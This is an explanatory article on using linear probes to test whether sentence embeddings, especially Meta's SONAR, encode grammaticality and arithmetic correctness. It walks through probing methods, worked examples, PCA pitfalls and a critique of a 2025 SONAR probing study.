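# Whether linear probes reveal correctness information in sentence embeddings

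## Sentence embeddings, linear probes and what "correct" can mean

A sentence embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole sentence or short text. Search engines, translation systems and document classifiers use these vectors because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The numbers are learned in training, and no engineer decides what each one should mean, so researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the vectors to find out what information they contain. If a simple probe can predict from the vector alone whether a sentence was in the past tense, the vector contains tense information in an accessible form.

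Sentence embeddings are less obviously likely to encode correctness than tense. Correctness can mean that a sentence is grammatical, a sum is right, a program works or a claim is true, and search and translation don't obviously require embeddings to encode any of these.

### From a sentence to one vector

A language-processing network first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, mixing into each one information from the tokens around it. The network that does this is the encoder. For a sentence of n tokens it puts out n vectors, h₁ to hₙ, and the usual way to get one vector from them is to average them, which practitioners call mean-pooling:

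e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The average has the same length however long the sentence was. Another option is to keep only one token's vector. This suits language models that read from left to right, where only the last token's activation (its vector at a given layer) can depend on the whole text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the activation over the full stop that ends a statement. A vector used to summarize a statement in this way is a statement vector. The exact position matters, because when they took the last word instead, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

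Most embedding models have only an encoder. A text autoencoder adds a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the text from the vector, so readers can see what information the vector kept. NickyP's *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tested several of these models. Meta's SONAR reproduced a paragraph about vectors of 1,024 and 1,536 numbers nearly word for word, while a model built on the T5 language model returned "1025 pixels" and a dimension of 536. SONAR also made a mistake. The original said that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English, but SONAR's output, though fluent and close in wording, swapped the two languages.

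A sparse autoencoder is a different tool with a similar name. It takes a vector that a model has already produced, represents it as a few active features from a very large set, and reconstructs the vector from those features. Its input and output are vectors, not text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) mentions a feature for words beginning with "w" that a sparse autoencoder found in a small language model.

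### SONAR

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, presented an encoder and a decoder that work in 200 languages. Each has 24 layers, and both were initialized from the weights of NLLB 1B, a translation model. The decoder in an ordinary translation model can attend to every token vector of the source sentence, but SONAR's decoder receives only the mean of those vectors, a single vector of 1,024 numbers. Each token vector also has 1,024 numbers at every layer, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), so averaging is the only compression. Duquenne and colleagues also tried taking the maximum of each entry across tokens, which gave worse results, and using the end-of-sentence token's vector, which made training unstable.

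Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does. SONAR's loss has three terms:

L = L_MT + 0.1 · L_MSE + 0.01 · L_DAE

L_MT is the translation term, which is high when the decoder fails to produce a sentence's translation from the sentence's vector. L_MSE is the mean squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and it pulls the two together. L_DAE is the denoising autoencoding term, for which the encoder gets a damaged copy of a text and the decoder must reproduce the original.

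The tiny weight on the last term was chosen by experiment. The table gives averages over the 200 languages. BLEU measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The search test involves finding a sentence's translation among near-copies with a changed name, number or causal relation, and lower scores are better.

| Training loss | Rebuilding the input (BLEU) | Translating into English (BLEU) | Search errors (%) |
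|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Translation + plain autoencoding | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation + 0.1 denoising | 41.6 | 31.6 | 26.2 |
| Translation + 0.1 similarity | 27.2 | 31.7 | 14.3 |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.4 | 32.9 | 15.2 |

When training included plain autoencoding, one vector could hold almost the entire wording of a sentence. But copying was so easy that the model stopped giving translations similar vectors, and search errors more than tripled. Duquenne and colleagues therefore replaced plain autoencoding with denoising autoencoding and gave it a hundredth of the weight of the translation objective. They then froze the encoder, which kept the vectors unchanged, and trained the decoder further, which raised the reconstruction score to 41.7.

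SONAR can be used as an autoencoder, but it was trained mostly on translation. No term in the loss directly trains its vectors to encode whether a sentence is true or a sum is correct, and the loss is lowest when the decoder translates a false sentence without correcting it. If SONAR vectors do separate correct from incorrect sentences, that separation is a by-product of training for other purposes.

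The vectors keep more than meaning. Shardlow (2025), in *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, encoded and decoded 2,000 difficult sentences and their simplified versions. The difficult sentences had an American school reading grade of 11.25 before encoding and 11.18 after decoding, while the simplified ones went from 8.46 to 8.55. This kind of evidence calls for some caution because, as Duquenne and colleagues point out, a decoder may use what it learned about the language in training to restore details that the vector never held. A probe avoids that problem because it reads the vector directly.

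Since 2023, researchers have also used sentence vectors to generate text. Meta's Large Concept Model (2024) writes by predicting the vector of the next sentence instead of the next token, and the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) places it among current attempts to model language above the level of tokens. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant that passes each predicted vector through SONAR's frozen decoder. An ordinary token-by-token model still wrote better stories (9.1 against 7.1 for grammar at the largest size, with GPT-4o as judge). On a test of retrieving exact numbers from long texts, the variant got 21.6% right with the decoder frozen and 41% when the decoder was allowed to adapt, which suggests that SONAR's original encoder and decoder handle digits poorly. SONAR's successor, *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues,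 2026), extends the space to more than 4,200 language varieties and adds program code and mathematical expressions to the training data. Its encoder starts from a Llama language model and takes the sentence vector from a special token instead of averaging over tokens, but the vector still has 1,024 numbers. Its training also pushes a sentence away from near-copies such as its own negation, which SONAR's 2023 loss did not do.

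### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached small classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers: they take a reading and leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no property their formula reduces to

p = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector under study, w holds one weight for each entry of x, w · x is the weighted sum of those entries, and b is a constant. The function σ converts w · x + b to a probability between 0 and 1. The probability exceeds one half exactly when w · x + b is greater than zero, so a linear probe compares a weighted sum with a threshold. For a SONAR vector, the probe has 1,024 weights and one constant. Researchers call w the probe direction and interpret it as the direction in embedding space in which the property increases.

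Linear probes are deliberately weak because a stronger classifier's success would reveal less about the embedding. The text of a sentence determines whether it is grammatical, and so does any vector from which the text can be reconstructed, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer by itself. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as raw computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the image. Similarly, a network's layers cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it into a form that a linear probe can use. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last.

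In the same paper, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not show that training put the property in the network's layers.

Researchers commonly fit w in one of three ways. Logistic regression finds the w and b that minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training examples, where y is 1 for a correct example and 0 for an incorrect one. Any local minimum of this sum is also a global minimum, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse solution. The difference of class means requires no search. It sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average of the vectors for correct examples and μ₋ is the average for incorrect ones. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts this difference for how the vectors' entries vary together within each class. It sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is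 the within-class covariance matrix.

The choice of method affects how w can be interpreted. If the vectors also vary along an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression will tilt w away from that feature. This can improve classification, but w then no longer points along the truth direction. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means when they want to find the direction itself. They also prove that logistic regression and discriminant analysis find the same direction when the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

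### A probe worked by hand

In a simplified example, four sentences have vectors with two entries instead of 1,024. The correct sentences are at (2, 2) and (6, 4), and the incorrect ones are at (1, 1) and (5, 1).

The mean is (4, 3) for the correct sentences and (3, 1) for the incorrect ones, so the difference of means gives w = (1, 2). The correct sentences score 2 + 2·2 = 6 and 6 + 2·4 = 14, and the incorrect ones score 3 and 7. A natural threshold is 7.5, the score of the point halfway between the means. The correct sentence at (2, 2) falls below it, so the probe classifies three of the four sentences correctly.

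The first entry causes the problem because it varies widely within both classes for reasons unrelated to correctness. Its within-class variance is 4, the second entry's is 0.5, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying (1, 2) by the inverse of this covariance matrix gives w = (−1.5, 7). The correct sentences now score 11 and 19, the incorrect ones score 5.5 and −0.5, and the halfway point scores 8.75, so the probe classifies all four correctly.

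A fifth sentence, not used in training, has the embedding (3, 2). Its score is 9.5, which is 0.75 above the threshold, so the probe assigns it a probability of σ(0.75) ≈ 0.68 of being correct. If the sentence is incorrect, the probe has misclassified its only test example despite its training accuracy of 100%.

Researchers hold examples back for testing because training accuracy alone can be worthless in high dimensions. A linear probe on embeddings with 1,024 entries can fit any labelling of up to 1,025 points, even a random one, unless the points line up in some special way. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. A property is decodable if some classifier can predict it on examples outside the training set, and linearly decodable if a linear probe can. Decodability does not show that the model uses the property.

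Test accuracy should be compared with chance level, the score of a guesser who ignores the vector. This is 50% when half the examples are correct. If 90% of the examples are in one class, always naming that class scores 90%, so a probe's 88% accuracy is not evidence that it found anything. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct example scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The difference-of-means probe above gives the correct examples scores of 6 and 14 and the incorrect ones 3 and 7. It ranks three of the four pairs properly, all except 6 and 7, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples backwards, which still shows that it has found a signal.

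Principal component analysis (PCA) works without labels. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A scatter plot of the first two components shows 1,024-dimensional embeddings in two dimensions. For the four sentences above, the first component runs roughly along (1, 0.44) and accounts for 85% of the variance. The sentences fall along it in the order incorrect, correct, incorrect, correct. A linear probe separates the two classes without error, but someone who looked only at the first component would see no sign of that separation.

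Two clean clusters in a PCA plot also need careful interpretation. They show that whatever separates them is among the largest differences in that dataset, which depends partly on how the dataset was assembled. Marks and Tegmark built theirs to vary little in anything except truth. In a less controlled dataset, the clusters could just as well reflect sentence length or vocabulary.

### Four senses of "correct"

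Training a probe requires labels, and someone has to decide what they represent. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. One of their examples is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. With the same network and board positions, probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when the feature was redefined as whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

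"Correct" covers at least four features, and a text can have one of them while it lacks another.

| Sense | What settles it | An example that has it and lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The grammar of the language | "The result of 7 + 5 is 13." Good grammar, wrong sum. |
| Valid by rule or calculation | Arithmetic, a programming language, the rules of a game | A Python function that runs without error and prints "Denver is in Vietnam". It works, and what it prints is false. |
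| True of the world | The facts | "Paris are in France." True, but ungrammatical. |
| Right as the model's own answer | The question together with the facts | "France", in reply to a question about where Paris is. A right answer, but a lone word states nothing that could be true or false. |

The second and third senses overlap, because a wrong sum is also a false statement. Marks and Tegmark count "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" among their factual statements, along with statements about the locations of cities. However, a reader can work out a sum from the sentence alone, but has to already know which country Denver is in. Marks and Tegmark also distinguish truth from question answering and from obedience. For example, a model that replies "Paris is in Egypt" when told to answer incorrectly has followed its instructions but made a false statement.

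The fourth sense also differs from the others because its labels depend on the model. Researchers can label sentences, sums and city locations before running any model, but they can label a model's own answers only after collecting them, and one model may answer a question correctly while another gets it wrong.

### The 2025 SONAR study

Samuel Nellessen examined the first two senses of "correct" in SONAR in 2025, in a project of about four days for the last week of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. The data were English sentences and scrambled versions of them, sums written in words and digits, short Python functions, and chess games in standard notation. For each type, Nellessen encoded correct and incorrect examples, plotted the vectors with PCA, and trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the two groups.

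The hypothesis behind it was that correctness should help reconstruction. Rebuilding a text from 1,024 numbers is easier if the text is known to follow rules, so training might lead the encoder to record whether it does. This applies less directly to SONAR, because its loss gives reconstruction a weight of only 0.01. But the same argument can be made for translation, where the decoder also has to write a whole sentence from the vector. It is harder to say whether the encoder or the decoder would hold the knowledge of the rules. A decoder that has learned grammar well can produce well-formed sentences without help from the vector, which would then need to carry extra information only for texts that break the rules.

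## Grammatical and scrambled sentences in SONAR

Nellessen first compared English sentences with random text, and the two groups formed separate clusters in a PCA plot of their SONAR vectors. Nellessen set this result aside because random text is not the same as ungrammatical text. Random text also differs from ordinary sentences in vocabulary and subject matter, and either difference could have produced the clusters.

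The second experiment paired each grammatical sentence with the same words in jumbled order, so that both classes had the same vocabulary. This time the PCA plot showed no clear separation. A logistic regression probe still classified 94% of the training sentences and 93% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The small gap suggests that the probe did more than memorize its training sentences.

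### Why a plot and a probe can disagree

PCA ignores the labels, so it can miss a direction that separates the two classes if that direction accounts for little of the variation.

Suppose that each vector has two coordinates and that half the sentences are grammatical. The first coordinate, which might reflect subject matter, has a standard deviation of 10 and no link to grammar. The second has a mean of +2 for grammatical sentences and −2 for scrambled ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The variance is 100 along the first coordinate and 1² + 2² = 5 along the second. PCA's first component therefore follows the first coordinate, which accounts for 95% of the variance, and the two classes overlap completely along it. A threshold at zero on the second coordinate is two standard deviations from each class mean, so it classifies about 97.7% of sentences correctly if the values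 are normally distributed within each class.

More generally, if the class means are +m and −m and the standard deviation within each class is s, then

variance along the direction = s² + m², and accuracy = Φ(m/s).

PCA ranks directions by s² + m², while the probe's accuracy depends on m/s. With s = 1, the grammar coordinate would become the first component only if m exceeded √99 (about 9.95), but the probe is already 97.7% accurate at m = 2.

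With only two coordinates, a plot of both components would still show the classes as two bands, but SONAR vectors have 1,024 coordinates. One more unrelated coordinate with a standard deviation of 3 would make grammar the third component, which a two-dimensional plot would not show. This is likely with Nellessen's pairs, because sentences on different subjects probably differ much more from each other than a sentence does from its jumbled version.

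Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar disagreement in two language models answering multiple-choice questions. In PCA plots, right and wrong options separated mainly in the middle layers, but linear probes could still distinguish them in the last layers.

The opposite error is to trust a clean plot too much. Suppose that grammar has no effect on the vectors, but the ungrammatical examples happen to be much longer. If length shifts one coordinate to a mean of +20 for one class and −20 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5 within each, that coordinate has a variance of 425 and becomes the first component. The plot then shows two clear clusters caused by length alone. A probe wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would score almost 100% on the same data. Fixing it requires a better dataset, which is why Nellessen replaced the random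 text.

Wong and colleagues had the same problem. In their simplest prompts, they stated an object's colour and then asked for it, so the correct option was the only one that repeated a colour from the question. They acknowledged that the split in their plots might reflect this repetition instead of correctness. They therefore trained their probes on school science questions, where repetition is a weaker clue to the correct answer, and applied the same probe direction to the colour questions. It ranked the options perfectly in the middle and late layers, with an AUROC of 1.0. The PCA plots for the science questions were much less clear.

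### What jumbling changes besides grammar

Scrambling a sentence keeps its words but breaks up almost all its pairs of adjacent words. A ten-word sentence has nine such pairs, and a random reordering preserves fewer than one of them on average (0.9). A classifier that used only the frequency of word pairs in English could therefore detect many scrambled sentences without using any grammar.

Capitals and punctuation could also reveal which sentences were jumbled. If they move with their words, a jumbled ten-word sentence begins with the capitalized word only one time in ten. Calling a text grammatical whenever it starts with a capital would then be right for every intact sentence and nine in ten jumbled ones, or 95% overall, which is slightly better than the probe. Nellessen does not report lowercasing the text or keeping the punctuation in place, nor a text-only baseline that would show how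 accurate such surface cues are.

Scrambling a sentence usually destroys its meaning as well as its grammar. SONAR's training rewards vectors that a decoder can translate, so incoherence might affect a vector more than bad grammar does. Two kinds of control sentence could show whether a probe detects grammar or coherence. "The kettle married a Tuesday" is grammatical but makes no sense. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which has the wrong verb form but a clear meaning, with its capital and full stop in the right places. A probe for grammar should classify the first as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical.

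Years before SONAR, *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, each with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. Two of the tasks alter word order. In the bigram shift task, half the sentences have two neighbouring words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" Human judges got 98% right. In the coordination inversion task, half the sentences have their two clauses swapped. For example, "They might be only memories" moves from the start of a sentence to the end, after "but". The result is often still grammatical, so this task tests whether the ideas come in a natural order more than whether the grammar is correct. Human judges got 85% right.

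A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs scored 63.8% on bigram shift. Swapping two adjacent words in the middle of a sentence changes only three pairs, so the same classifier would probably do much better on fully scrambled sentences.

Conneau and colleagues also tried averaging ready-made word vectors, which discards word order, and got 50.8%. SONAR's embeddings are averages too, and Nellessen's paired sentences contain the same words. If SONAR's token vectors depended only on the words, both sentences in a pair would have practically identical embeddings. Unless the 93% score comes from changes to the tokens themselves, SONAR's encoder must add information about word order to the token vectors before averaging them.

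It is less clear that training is responsible. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression probes on bigram shift for two LSTM encoder designs, which process a text one word at a time, and one convolutional design, which combines neighbouring words.

| Encoder's training | LSTM, last state (%) | LSTM, maximum over words (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 52.2 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
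| Rebuilding the input | 60.1 | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| Translating into French | 59.6 | 71.2 | 63.7 |
| Producing a parse tree | 74.9 | 80.0 | 80.9 |

In the design that scored highest without training, an encoder with random weights did about as well as one trained on reconstruction or translation. Conneau and colleagues suggest that passing word vectors through a random recurrent network already gives them a form of position information. In the other two designs, reconstruction training raised the score by six to eight points. Together, these results give mixed support to Nellessen's hypothesis that learning to rebuild text leads an encoder to record correctness. Only training on parse trees, which teaches sentence structure directly, helped a lot in all three designs. Nellessen reported no comparison with an untrained SONAR encoder, so it is unclear how much of the 93% comes from training.

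### From scrambled words to rules of grammar

Most grammatical mistakes are subtler than scrambling. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which contains 10,657 example sentences from linguistics textbooks and articles. About 70% are acceptable, and the others contain errors such as "Maryann should leaving" or "Kim persuaded it to rain". The corpus leaves out sentences that are odd only because of facts about the world or that only break schoolroom rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. Five linguistics PhD students judged a sample of 200 sentences, and their majority verdict matched the published label for 87% of them.

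Warstadt and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish real sentences from fake ones. Some of the fakes came from a small language model, and others were real sentences with some words rearranged. All the text was in lower case, so the networks could not use capital letters as a cue. They then tested the networks on CoLA without further training, using the Matthews correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Learning to recognize fake sentences had taught the networks only a little about the errors that interest linguists. They scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on sentences from the corpus's main sources and between 0.06 and 0.18 on sentences from other publications, while individual human judges averaged 0.64 and 0.74, respectively.

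Results from newer language models are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from books and newspaper text and damaged a copy of each by inserting random tokens, deleting tokens or shuffling a stretch of five. They trained linear probes on the last token's activation in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then tested the probes on CoLA and on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs (nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical). The probes separated good sentences from bad ones better than string probability, which is the probability the language model itself assigns to the text, here adjusted for length.

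Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable and more plausible, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the probes were detecting these properties instead of grammaticality. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one described something implausible, string probability separated them better than the probes did. Probe scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with string probability (coefficients between 0.09 and 0.47). A probe trained on crudely damaged sentences can therefore find a direction that also separates subtler errors, at least in these models. Running Nellessen's probe on BLiMP without retraining would show whether this holds for SONAR.

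Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, trained difference-of-means probes on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook instead of artificially damaged sentences. They tested the probes on BLiMP's 67 datasets, each of which covers one kind of error. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Across 25 language models, the share of datasets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13% for a model with 14 million parameters to 94% for one with 14 billion.

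They also ran several controls, which would be useful for SONAR too:

- **Position of the error.** In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until the verb. Probes trained on the token just before an error found essentially no signal, while probes trained at the error or at the end of the sentence did.
- **Probability.** They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had been relying on probability, this should have ruined them, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.
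- **Other properties.** Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error succeeded on 56% of the grammar datasets on average, but on only 11% of the datasets about properties such as plausibility, factual truth or emotional arousal.

The 11% is not zero, and Li and Kim conclude that their probe directions combine grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability.

### Does the probe work in other languages?

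Nellessen also applied the English probe's weights to sentences in other languages and reported that they worked there too, but gave no figures. Nellessen interpreted this to mean that SONAR has a language-independent representation of grammar that captures universal patterns of syntax.

Some of this transfer would be expected for any property. SONAR's training pulls translations together, so if an English sentence has the vector x, its Spanish translation has a vector x + d, where d is usually small. The probe's score for the translation is

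w · (x + d) + b = (w · x + b) + w · d

If w · d is small too, the two sentences get nearly the same score, whether the probe is for grammar, tense or topic. Duquenne and colleagues looked for each sentence's translation by finding the closest vector, which failed 1.4% of the time on average across 200 languages. Intact Spanish sentences should therefore mostly fall on the grammatical side, even though SONAR vectors carry some information about the source language.

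Jumbled Spanish sentences are a better test. Jumbled text has no proper translation, so the similarity term in SONAR's training doesn't specifically push jumbled Spanish towards jumbled English. The denoising term uses damaged text, but it trains the model to recover the original, which if anything should make damaged and intact versions more alike. Separate accuracies for intact and jumbled sentences would therefore be more informative than a single score. Good accuracy on jumbled text still wouldn't rule out the surface cues, since Spanish and French sentences also begin with a capital and end with a full stop.

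Jumbling is also a less reliable way to make ungrammatical text in languages with freer word order. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, note that researchers who adapted the 2018 probing tasks to Polish dropped bigram shift for this reason. Eger and colleagues trained separate probes for English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian, and found that the way encoders and tasks compared in English did not carry over to the other languages. This finding leaves open whether one probe's weights can work in several languages.

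Wang and colleagues tested that directly by applying their English-trained probes to six other languages. The table gives AUROC for the largest Gemma model they used (9 billion parameters).

| Language | English-trained probe | String probability |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |

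The probe does better than guessing in every language, but it comes close to separating the classes well only in Swedish. The test sets differ in difficulty, so the numbers don't reliably rank the languages. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, possibly because English dominates the models' training data. These results support a partly shared representation of grammaticality in language models. SONAR's training aligns languages much more directly, so its probe might transfer better, but we can't tell without figures.

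Nellessen's method also included testing whether probes transfer between domains, such as by using the grammar probe on sums or code, but the study reports no results from this test. A single direction that separated both grammatical sentences from scrambled ones and correct sums from incorrect ones would be evidence of a general representation of correctness, but separate probes for each domain cannot provide such evidence.

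### Looking for features that detect errors

A probe can combine small signals from hundreds of entries, so its success does not mean that a model has a dedicated error detector. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used sparse autoencoders to search for one. They gave each feature a sensitivity score equal to its average activation on ungrammatical sentences minus its average on their grammatical partners. They then set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

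If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect the ungrammatical ones more. Hardy and Padó tested six models on the 13 types of grammatical phenomenon in BLiMP. The first prediction held for 6 to 13 phenomena, depending on the model. All three predictions held, with statistically significant results, for one phenomenon in GPT-2 and for none in the other five models.

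Removing the features for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 on average, but it also raised that of grammatical sentences by 0.23. The features seem to affect the probability the model assigns to sentences in general. Hardy and Padó caution that their score may have missed the right features, that the sparse autoencoders may have merged them with others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers.

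Their negative result is compatible with the successful probes. Wang and colleagues found that a probe could work well using only about ten neurons selected from the whole network, but probes on randomly chosen neurons also did better than chance. A linear probe can therefore easily read information about grammar even if no single feature is reserved for that information.

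## Right and wrong sums in SONAR

Nellessen next used sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", where Z was either the sum or a random number, to test whether SONAR captures something like logic beyond surface patterns of language. A wrong sum is a subtler error than a scrambled sentence, because "The result of 7 + 5 is 13" differs from the correct version in only one number.

For addition, a logistic regression probe classified 80% of the training sentences and 76% of the test sentences correctly. For subtraction and multiplication, the probes scored below chance, though Nellessen gives no exact figures. Nellessen concluded that the result for addition probably reflects patterns in SONAR's training data rather than calculation. Small sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 appear often in text, usually with the right answer, so an encoder could represent them as familiar phrases.

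An even simpler explanation is that the random numbers tended to be smaller or larger than the correct answers, in which case a probe could score well above 50% from the size of Z alone. Nellessen does not state how the study drew these numbers.

### What one threshold can do with three numbers

None of the following calculations comes from Nellessen's study. They assume an idealized vector that holds X, Y and Z as three exact linear coordinates and contains nothing else of use. A linear probe on this vector computes

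score = aX + bY + cZ + d

and labels the sum correct if the score is above zero. A sum really is correct if D = Z − X − Y equals zero. In the three-dimensional space of X, Y and Z, the correct sums therefore lie on a plane, with answers that are too small on one side and answers that are too large on the other. A linear probe cuts the space in two, so it can put the correct sums at the edge of one half, but it cannot separate them from the wrong answers on both sides. That would take two thresholds, one just below D = 0 and one just above.

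One threshold can still beat guessing. Suppose that half the sentences are correct, that X and Y are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, and that a wrong Z is also uniform between 0 and 100. Wrong answers then never exceed 100, while correct ones do so half the time. Labelling a sum correct whenever Z is above 100 gets every wrong sum right and half of the correct ones:

accuracy = ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%

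This rule doesn't use X or Y. Counting the digits of Z would work almost as well, because nearly all numbers above the threshold have three digits and nearly all below it have one or two.

A probe that uses all three numbers can do better. If it places its threshold just below D = 0, all the correct sums fall on the right side. A wrong sum is misclassified only if Z is larger than X + Y. To find how often that happens, measure the numbers in hundreds, so that they run from 0 to 1. For a given Z, the pairs with X + Y < Z fill a triangle of area Z²/2, and the average of Z²/2 over all values of Z is 1/6. The probe therefore gets 5/6 of the wrong sums right:

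accuracy = ½ · 1 + ½ · 5/6 = 11/12 ≈ 92%

In this example, the score is 92% mostly because random answers tend to be too small, so it is not good evidence that the vector encodes correctness.

Training may not find the best threshold. On the same data, linear discriminant analysis gives the weights (−½, −½, 1) and labels a sum correct if Z − (X + Y)/2 is above 25. It is right on 87.5% of the correct sums and 74% of the wrong ones, or 81% overall. Logistic regression may find a different direction, but a probe given only the three numbers could easily reach Nellessen's 80% and 76%.

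The accuracy limit for a linear probe on these three numbers drops to 75% if wrong answers are above and below the true sum equally often. If c is positive, a larger Z gets a higher score for the same X and Y, so a probe that accepts the correct Z also accepts every larger Z, including half of the wrong answers. Its accuracy for that X and Y is then at most ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75%. If it rejects the correct Z, its accuracy is at most 50%. The same argument works in reverse if c is negative.

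If the errors also average to zero, logistic regression does not reach 75%, because the two classes have the same mean vector. At zero weights, the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to the difference between the class means, so it is zero here. The loss has no other minimum, so training leaves the weights at zero and gives every sentence a probability of one half. The AUROC of D is 0.5, because half of the wrong sums score above the correct ones and half below.

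### Size or familiarity?

In Nellessen's plot of the probe scores, the scores of the correct sums had two peaks, and the probe mistook some of these sums for incorrect ones. A probe that relied on size would produce this pattern if correct sums with large answers scored high and those with small answers scored low. A probe that relied on familiarity would also produce it if well-known sums fell in one peak and obscure ones in the other.

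The two explanations predict different results for easy sums. The probe should give 2 + 2 = 4 a high score if familiarity matters, but misclassify it if the cue is a large Z. Nellessen does not say which sums the probe misclassified.

Real SONAR vectors probably encode numbers less neatly than the idealized vector does. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) points out that word embeddings typically encode a number without context, while text embedding models encode it as part of a whole sentence or paragraph. The size explanation needs only a strong trace of Z, and there is some evidence that written numbers leave one. Janeiro and colleagues inspected the search errors of SONAR's successor and found that many seemed to involve unit conversions, where the model chose a sentence with the same number over one with the same quantity in another unit.

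### Scores below chance

A probe that finds no correctness information should score about 50%. Luck is one possible explanation for the lower scores on subtraction and multiplication. On a balanced test set of 100 sentences, random guessing gives a score of 45% or less about 18% of the time. Nellessen reports neither the scores nor the number of test sentences, so we can't tell whether the shortfall was larger than luck would usually produce.

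The scores are more surprising if the size of Z was available as a cue. If the numbers are again uniform between 0 and 100, and the larger one comes first in each subtraction, the difference is below 50 in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for a random number between 0 and 100. Labelling answers below 50 correct therefore gives 62.5% accuracy. For multiplication, 94% of products exceed 100, so size alone gives 97% accuracy if the random answers stop at 100. If they run up to 10,000, a threshold near 3,700 still gives 68%, because products are concentrated at the lower end. Either the study's numbers had a different distribution, or the probes couldn't detect the size of Z for these operations, or something in the evaluation lowered the scores.

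One way for an evaluation to do this is to separate matched examples. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), which deals with pitfalls in brain-imaging research, gives the example of patients and their matched controls ending up in different parts of the data. The equivalent here would be a training set with "The result of 47 + 35 is 82" and a test set with "The result of 47 + 35 is 61". These two sentences have almost the same wording, so their vectors are probably close together. Write them as m + δ and m − δ, where m is what they share. Their scores are

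w · m + b + w · δ and w · m + b − w · δ

With 1,024 weights and perhaps a few hundred training sentences, the probe can learn a high value of w · m + b for this sum. The wrong version then also gets a high score, and the probe labels it correct. If 80% of the sentences are in the training set, a test sentence's partner is there about 80% of the time. A probe that only copied the partner's label, and guessed when the partner was not in the training set, would have an accuracy of 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 10%. If both versions are in the training set, m cannot distinguish them, so the probe has to use δ.

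Nellessen built matched pairs for the grammar experiment but does not say whether the sums were paired too. If they were, the same problem would have affected addition, where a stronger cue could have outweighed it.

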